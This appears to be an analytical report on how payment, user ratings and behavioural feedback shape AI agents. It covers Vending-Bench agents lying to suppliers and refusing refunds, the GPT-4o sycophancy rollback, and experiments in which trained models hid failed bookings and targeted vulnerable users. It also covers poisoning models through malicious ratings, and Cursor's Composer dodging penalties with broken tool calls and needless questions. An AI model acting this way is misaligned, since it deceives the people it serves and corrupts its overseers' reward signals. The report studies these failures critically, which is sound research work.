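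The gain seems to have come from more computing power, a better model and a chance to correct mistakes. It doesn't show that resources motivated an agent. The model that had failed at scheduling didn't improve, because the software gave its scheduling tasks to a different model. The extra resources also don't meet Su's own conditions. They depended on how valuable the task was, not on whether the agent had done well before, so the agent couldn't earn them.

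To test for motivation, an experimenter would have to give the same model the same resources for the current task and vary only whether success brings more resources later.

### Su's simulation

Su's largest numbers come from a separate simulation in which a program, rather than a language model, acts as the agent and uses a formula to choose how much effort to make, from 0 to 1. Su compared four ways of managing this agent, running the simulation on 3,000 tasks at a time with 20 random seeds.

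Paying a bonus whenever the simulated agent claimed success had almost no effect on real success, which was 0.547 with the bonus and 0.544 without it. Su's full system adds checks, performance reviews, permissions the agent can earn, and a router that matches resources to each task. It raised success to 0.811, raised value per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67, and cut the rate of false claims from 0.333 to 0.115.

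A simulation like this can show what follows from Su's assumptions, but not whether a language model would respond the same way. Some of the simulated agent's effort also doesn't depend on reward. Su sets the parameter for intrinsic motivation at 0.3 in the full system and at zero in the other three, so the agent in the full system exerts an effort of 0.3 even without a reward. That is more than half of the average effort of 0.556 that Su reports for the full system.

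Even so, raising or cutting the bonus in the simulation had no clear effect on value per unit of cost, while removing the router lowered it from 16.67 to 3.56. So, as with the real models, most of the benefit came from assigning the right resources to each task.

### Agents told to make money

Payment affects an agent's behaviour far more when the agent is instructed to earn it. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business in a test called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs.

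In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged $8,018 in February. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them and got a 40% price cut. It also made up quotes from rival suppliers. In its review of the year, it listed refusing refunds among its successful strategies.

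Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Breaking an agreement to keep prices high can benefit customers, so the false quotes and missing refunds are the clearer cases of misconduct.

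Worse behaviour has often gone with higher earnings, at least among Anthropic's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and also earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had gone back to deceptive negotiation. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In a different business simulation, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But GPT-5.6 Sol earned slightly more than Opus 5 while breaking far fewer truces, so higher earnings don't require worse behaviour.

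These agents pursued money because Andon Labs had made it their goal, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether they would want money otherwise. A target for the number of drinks sold might have led to similar lies. Since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 behaved so differently in the same test, a model's training must also affect how far it will go for an assigned goal. If the models recognised that the customers were simulated, they might have been less careful than they would be with real ones.

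Agents running real shops have mostly had the opposite problem. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase made no profit because the agent made mistakes and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which changes helped. Futurism describes a similar kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom that lost its money and acquired items including a PlayStation 5, wine and live fish. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), seven real machines in company offices had made more than $14,000 in sales, but this figure doesn't show whether they made a profit.

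An agent told to make money may cheat its customers, or it may let them persuade it to give up its profits. The real shops ran on earlier models than the latest simulations, and they had human customers who enjoyed getting things cheaply. Both could explain the difference in behaviour.

### Would an agent turn down a bribe?

An agent that ignores a $1,000 tip on a chemistry question might still accept $1,000 to book the wrong hotel. Suppose it picks the action $a$ that maximises

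$$V(a) + \lambda M(a)$$

where $V(a)$ is how well the action fulfils its instructions, $M(a)$ is the money it expects to get, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is how much weight it gives to money. In an accuracy test, the correct answer has the highest $V$ and also the highest $M$. An agent with $\lambda = 0$ and an agent with $\lambda = 100$ will both try to give that answer, and they will score the same if they are equally capable. The test could tell them apart only if trying harder had a cost and also improved the answer.

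With a bribe, $V$ is higher for one action and $M$ is higher for another. Say the right hotel has $V = 10$ and brings the agent no money, while the wrong one has $V = 6$ and comes with a payment of 5. The agent takes the bribe if $6 + 5\lambda > 10$, which means $\lambda$ is above 0.8. The fact that a tip made no difference to how well the agent did at chemistry is almost no evidence about whether $\lambda$ is that high. The agent also already has the ability to book the wrong hotel, but a tip can't give it chemistry knowledge it lacks.

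Two of the studies tested some of the same models, and their results fit this account. In the Wharton tests, none of the added prompts significantly changed GPT-4o's accuracy on either benchmark. But when Nahum and colleagues let GPT-4o choose between two tasks, it picked the paid one 70.7% of the time, up from 51.1% when no payment was promised. For GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 50.1% to 83.7%.

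Nobody had told either model which task to do, so picking the paid one didn't break an instruction and doesn't show that either model would take a bribe. The promise may also have worked as a hint, since people usually offer money for the task they most want done.

In a better test, the experimenter would tell the booking agent to find the cheapest decent room, and a hotel's web page would offer the agent money to book a more expensive one. The experimenter would compare its bookings with those of an agent that saw the same page without the offer, and then raise the sum. Even then, the agent might refuse only because it didn't believe the hotel would pay. And if the travel site had told the agent to maximise the site's income, a payment to the site would also raise $V$, so the agent could take the hotel's money while following its instructions.

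## What do models learn when user ratings become training reward?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear, even when that was untrue or against their interests. OpenAI had withdrawn the update four days later. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so those ratings, unlike a tip promised in a prompt, could affect everyone who used ChatGPT.

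### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

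The main signal in OpenAI's training reward had been keeping sycophancy in check, and OpenAI believes that the update weakened its influence. In its simplest form, a combined reward looks like this, where $w$ is the share that comes from users:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. With $w = 0.3$, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.62. But if another change in the same update slightly raises the main signal's score for the flattering answer, to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training makes it more likely. Adding the users' ratings or making the other change alone would have left the frank answer ahead, so a developer who tested each separately would have found nothing wrong.

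This is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly. The incident is fairly good evidence that ratings can push a model towards sycophancy. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each change contributed, so we can't tell how far ratings alone would have pushed GPT-4o.

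The automated tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the user trial was less reassuring than it appeared, because it partly measured thumbs-ups, which the training had just rewarded. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it, although the *Model Spec* discourages it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

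By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised that deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Neither set of promises includes removing users' ratings from the training reward. The work also seems to have been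 slow. In October 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian technology report, OpenAI was still putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

### What a model learned from simulated users

In November 2024, five months before the update, Williams and colleagues published experiments in which a model learned much worse habits from ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. Another copy of the same model played these users, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini did.

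The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these using KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. They then ran further rounds, each with the updated model, until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiments covered four settings with 28 sub-settings, such as gambling, theft and flight booking.

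| Setting | Sub-settings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful | 12 | Almost always harmless | Encouraged drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking: the booking tool fails | 4 | Almost always harmless | Hid the failure |
| Advice: the user is unsure about trying something harmful | 8 | Sometimes harmful | Left out the drawbacks, so that many more users went ahead |
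| Politics: the user reveals an opinion | 4 | Often sycophantic | Agreed strongly with even the most extreme views |

In one conversation from the booking setting, the user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The agent calls the booking tool and gets a database error, which the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned such errors, and the agent learned three ways to avoid mentioning them. It could claim that the booking had gone through, ask for more details as if it hadn't tried yet, or talk the user out of the purchase, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

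The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which is surprising because nobody had told the model to lie and at the start it hardly ever did. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO may be good at picking up subtle differences between acceptable replies. A slightly more encouraging reply gets a slightly better rating, and the next round starts from a slightly more encouraging model. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

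The training also affected how the model reasoned. When the researchers gave a model from the therapy setting a private space to think before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this doesn't establish what the model was aiming at. But a developer who searched the reasoning for open scheming to get good ratings might find very little.

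### Why a model might exploit only a few users

Many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement to steal or drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Vulnerable users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and notes in the model's memory described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rated it badly, and the notes described them as independent.

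Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

It may seem odd that 98% of the ratings didn't outweigh the other 2%. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given everything in the model's context. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the rating by $g$ if the user is vulnerable and lowers it by $c$ if not. Encouragement then earns a better rating on average when

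$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c$$

If $g$ and $c$ are equal, encouragement earns more only when $p$ is above 0.5. For a model with no information about its users, $p$ is 0.02, and the best policy is to give everyone good advice. But if a note in the memory raises $p$ to 0.9 for one user, encouragement earns more from that user, while good advice still earns more from the rest. The 2% affects how often vulnerable users appear in training, but not which reply they rate higher.

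The model can learn to target vulnerable users even when the note doesn't mention gullibility. In two follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable. In the first, the vulnerable users differed only in that their favourite colour was red instead of blue, and the model learned to exploit them even faster. In the second, the users' first messages were identical, so the model had to identify the vulnerable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

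This is also a reason to expect more trouble from users' ratings than from paid annotators' ratings. A model usually has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's rating comes with the user's messages, and often with information from earlier conversations. The more a product adapts to each user, the more chances the model has to learn what that user can be persuaded to do or believe.

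### Two remedies and their side effects

Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into each round of training, using two public datasets of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In the therapy setting, this didn't reduce harmful behaviour much, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter. One applied a list of principles, another scored harm from 1 to 5, and a third used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

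In the booking setting, filtering could stop the agent from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the agent then learned to steer the user away from booking at all. Honest reports of an error still got bad ratings, so the best-rated behaviour left after filtering was to change the user's mind. This is arguably worse for the developer, because a traveller without a room will eventually complain, while one who decided not to travel may never suspect anything.

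In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. Even if a filter classifies each conversation correctly by its own standard, the ones it lets through can consistently push the model towards harmful behaviour.

Standard tests missed most of this harmful behaviour. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. This is probably because the benchmark questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores without making the model much safer in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks would have concluded that the added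 data was working.

An AI judge did better when it read the model's replies to the kind of prompts used in training, at least when the harm was obvious. It often missed the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. Outside researchers can't easily repeat this check, because only the developer has the training prompts. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy would probably catch another model that flatters everyone, but one that flatters only a small minority could still pass.

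### Real ratings at Meta

Simulated users gave all the ratings in these experiments, and some of the conditions were artificial. For example, the booking tool consistently failed, and users who took up a harmful habit tended to enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The same kind of small model played both the assistant and most of the users, so the assistant may have learned to please a language model rather than a person.

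Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Given the 2% result, it can happen even if only a few real users reward bad behaviour. Repeated trials with real people would have been expensive and, in settings such as drug use, possibly unethical. They also point to a study from around the same time by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

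The reply works best for the booking agent. Users can't mark down an error they can't see, and they probably dislike hearing that a booking failed, so this result doesn't require them to be gullible. But real travellers find out later, and some would complain. If a developer used those complaints in training, the agent would have a different reward.

Meta has trained a model on real ratings and tested it on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart symbol that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts.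 Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The two models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first model, and the one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

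The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. So the trouble came mostly from what hearts measure. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave the chatbot lower scores for refusing requests that should be refused. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Hearts are therefore a reasonable guide to whether people enjoy the product, but they provide little information about whether its answers are true.

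These effects are much milder than those Williams and colleagues found. One reason may be that Meta kept its other rewards in place, as OpenAI did, and limited the weight on hearts. But Han and colleagues mostly examined tone, helpfulness and safety scores. They didn't report testing whether the model lied about hidden errors or treated vulnerable users differently. Their study confirms that real ratings teach a model superficial habits, but it doesn't show whether they would also teach it to deceive.

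### Do people prefer flattery?

Ratings can only teach a model to flatter people if people rate flattery higher. In two experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than other answers, both when they read about a hypothetical situation and when they chatted with the model themselves. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

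The preference seems to have limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be extremely sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. The accurate version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7%.

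People liked the accurate version least. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable.

People may have disliked the accurate version because it disagreed with them or because the disagreement came with a colder tone, and the experiment didn't separate the two. If the tone was the cause, a developer could fix the problem by making an accurate model warmer. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so no one in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

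Two other studies found that people can react badly to too much flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read answers about work and personal conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated the quality of neutral or supportive answers higher than that of critical or sycophantic ones. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants distrusted an agent that complimented them and always adopted their opinion, and one compared it to a "yes man". Others appreciated being challenged, as long as the agent acknowledged their view first.

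Together, these studies suggest that users mainly give low ratings to blunt disagreement, and that beyond a certain point more flattery doesn't raise ratings and may even lower them. Training on average ratings should then produce an agreeable model rather than a grotesquely flattering one, so it is a little puzzling that GPT-4o became so flattering. One possible explanation is that flattery that seems pleasant in a single reply becomes irritating after a few days. Another is that people object to flattery only when they notice it, and a model that adapts to each user can offer a kind that the user doesn't notice.

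Real conversations provide some evidence for the second explanation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over personal moral judgements or decisions to the model. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

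Some conversations showed signs that harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users had acted on the model's judgement or sent messages it had written for them, which they often regretted. But the share was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. As in the booking problem, people don't give a lower rating for an error they haven't discovered. This also suggests a weakness in OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer gives people time to regret a message they sent, but someone who still believes something false may remain satisfied for years.

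These are correlations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody can tell how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. People who confide in a chatbot may simply be more inclined to give a thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the preference carries over into training. They took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Its choices were about as likely as the average reply to encourage this kind of dependence. A developer's own reward model can therefore avoid the bias in raw ratings, though this one did little to reduce the behaviour.

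The pull towards pleasing people is probably strongest in personal conversations. At Meta, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. According to figures Anthropic published in 2026, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It is also hard to check whether advice in these areas was good, so ratings are less likely to be accurate.

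### Users who set out to change the model

Some users might use ratings to change what the model tells everyone else, unlike the users discussed so far, who rated what they liked. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what such a user could achieve with an ordinary account, which lets them write prompts and rate replies but not write the replies.

Researchers trained small open models on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. Afterwards, a model choosing between a true and a false statement about an invented animal picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. When the malicious ratings favoured an insecure way of writing code, the model used it in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer wouldn't have noticed the problem from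 that test.

The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share of the total. A hundred were enough for a measurable effect, and the attack on financial news still succeeded 73% of the time when ordinary ratings outnumbered malicious ones by a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. Honest ratings of restaurant bookings, for example, don't correct a false belief about the stock market.

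The results were weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the original amount of data, it went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. It was easier to train the model to produce insecure code, perhaps because it could already write such code and only had to come to prefer it. A different training method also reduced the effect. With that method, the model chose the false statement about the animal only 11% of the time.

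These models had about 7 billion weights, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that companies use. A few hundred ratings that all favour the same unusual claim should be fairly easy to spot if a developer looks for them, but ratings that favour something plausible would be harder to spot.

In the booking agent's case, this lets the hotel influence the agent despite having no authority over it. Hotel staff can open accounts as travellers and give a thumbs-up whenever the agent recommends their hotel. If the developer trains on ratings without checking where they came from, those thumbs-ups will count as much as a real traveller's.

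## What do agents learn from what users do?

A travel site can learn a lot about its booking agent from what travellers do, without asking for ratings. Some travellers cancel the room an hour later, some write back "I said near the station", and some use the agent again for their next trip. A judgement that the developer infers from such behaviour is called implicit feedback. It can become training reward just as a thumbs-up can, and it is somewhat harder to fake, because hotel staff would have to book rooms to create a record of satisfied guests, while a thumbs-up takes them a second.

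Developers like implicit feedback mainly because there is so much of it. Few replies from Meta's chatbot get a heart, but the autocomplete model in Cursor's AI code editor handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions as they work. Implicit feedback also comes from people who never press a rating button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that asking for ratings can be disruptive, while *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that people who use a writing assistant correct its drafts anyway.

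Users' behaviour can also be a better sign than their ratings of whether the work was useful. A programmer may give a thumbs-up to code that looks right, then delete it when it fails. A follow-up message can indicate which part of an answer was wrong. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets something else, and complains. The training method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer. Words that become less likely were probably part of the problem.

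People delete good code when their plans change, and keep bad code they haven't read. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of follow-up messages helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Accepted code and kept code

Cursor first trained on live behaviour with its autocomplete model, Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

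$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions probably stayed about the same, and the benefit to users was fewer bad ones.

Whether users accept a suggestion is a poor measure of how much it helps, because people will accept almost any short, obvious completion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance had favoured short, simple suggestions in its Copilot assistant. GitHub also began to count the characters that users accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then produced completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments, which GitHub had to penalise.

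### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained that Cursor had started training Composer on real use as well because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

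In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, users get the new version and the next cycle starts. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

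The speed matters because a policy gradient update estimates how to improve a policy from actions that the same policy took, and a week-old record contains the actions of an older policy. Cursor also warns that training on old data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor does not report the underlying rates or how long an edit had to last. As in OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o, the first two measures are close to what the training rewards. An agent can raise the share of its edits that people keep by avoiding difficult edits, and Composer at one point learned to do something like this.

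### Two ways to avoid a penalty

The first problem involved Composer's tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1, and that a task has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of

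$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

A broken call produces no training example, so the agent is never penalised for making one. Suppose the agent attempts the task 90% of the time and makes a broken call the other 10%. Under the update rule used earlier for the booking agent, with the same learning rate of 1, a failed attempt makes further attempts less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of a broken call rises from 10% to about 12%. A successful attempt lowers it to about 8%. Failed attempts are four times as common as successful ones, so broken calls tend to become more frequent even though the algorithm never rewards them.

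Cursor writes that Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a penalty by deliberately making a broken call. Perhaps it did, but training would favour broken calls that avoided the penalty whether or not Composer understood why.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, an attempt with a chance $p$ of success has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, which is higher than −1 whenever $p$ is above zero. So the agent should attempt any task it has some chance of completing.

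The second problem was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. If a question scores 0 in the invented example, asking earns more on average than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success. Tab's reward has the same structure, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back when it was unsure, whereas a coding agent that always holds back is useless.

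A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, so Cursor couldn't simply treat questions as failures. It noticed through monitoring that Composer was making far fewer edits, and changed the reward function until the edit rate stabilised. Cursor doesn't say what the change was. One option would be a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.3, the agent in the example would ask only when its chance of success was below 35%. If the penalty were too large, the agent would go back to editing before it knew what the user wanted.

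### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argues that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report.

Reward hacking also happens in simulations. Cursor had Composer 2.5 rebuild features that had been deleted from real codebases, with automated tests as the reward, and this led to unexpected reward hacking. But the two live cases are weak evidence that users correct the problem. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were probably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded this. Cursor found through monitoring that the model was asking too many questions, while the reward was still encouraging this. In both cases,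 employees had to notice the problem and change the reward.

Cursor also argues that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model. This is true by definition, but the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt.

Another limit is that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By then, a programmer will probably have noticed code that doesn't run, an edit to the wrong file, an ignored instruction or a pointless question, but many other faults take longer to appear. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used automatic code checkers to examine about 300,000 changes made with five AI coding assistants, and gave examples of how long particular faults lasted.

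| Fault in AI-written code | Time until someone fixed it |
|---|---|
| An error handler that silently hid failures | Hours |
| An unused variable | One day |
| A constant that the code used but never defined | Over three weeks |
| An undefined variable that made a function crash | 42 days |
| A web request with no time limit | Still there more than a year later |

How soon people notice a fault seems to depend more on how soon they run into it than on how serious it is. In one case, someone removed a harmless unused variable long before anyone fixed a crash, and a crash in a rarely used function can go unfixed for weeks. Of the faults that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, although most of these problems made code harder to maintain rather than causing failures.

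Other harms can't be traced to any one edit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 software projects that adopted Cursor, all before Composer's live training, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code checkers rose by 30% and the complexity of the code by 41%, and these increases lasted. A programmer who keeps a slightly clumsy edit gives it a good score, but the problems it causes appear months later, throughout the code that depends on it.

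Even code that survives for months may not be good. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed AI-written and human-written code in 182 projects for about a year. People changed or removed the two at similar rates overall, but AI-written code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the same design to different data and also found no significant difference in survival. Its result for corrective changes depended on how the purpose of each change was classified, so that finding is less secure. Since it is hard to identify repairs even with a year of data, a reward computed within an hour is unlikely to reflect them reliably.

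Waiting to ask users for feedback until after the outcome can help if they can see the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant to please simulated customers who couldn't see the products' specifications. When the customers judged it straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell until they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case the assistant falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customers learned how the purchase had turned out before judging the assistant, both satisfaction and value rose. But users don't always discover a problem. For example, a programmer may never learn that a web request has no time limit.

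### Training for sales, votes and attention

Cursor's users want working code, and Cursor at least tries to reward it, but a seller who trains an agent on sales is rewarding purchases that buyers may later regret. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn to win over an audience, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets: sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

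El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who said what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to produce the message that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material.

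These results are for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

| Market | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
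| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
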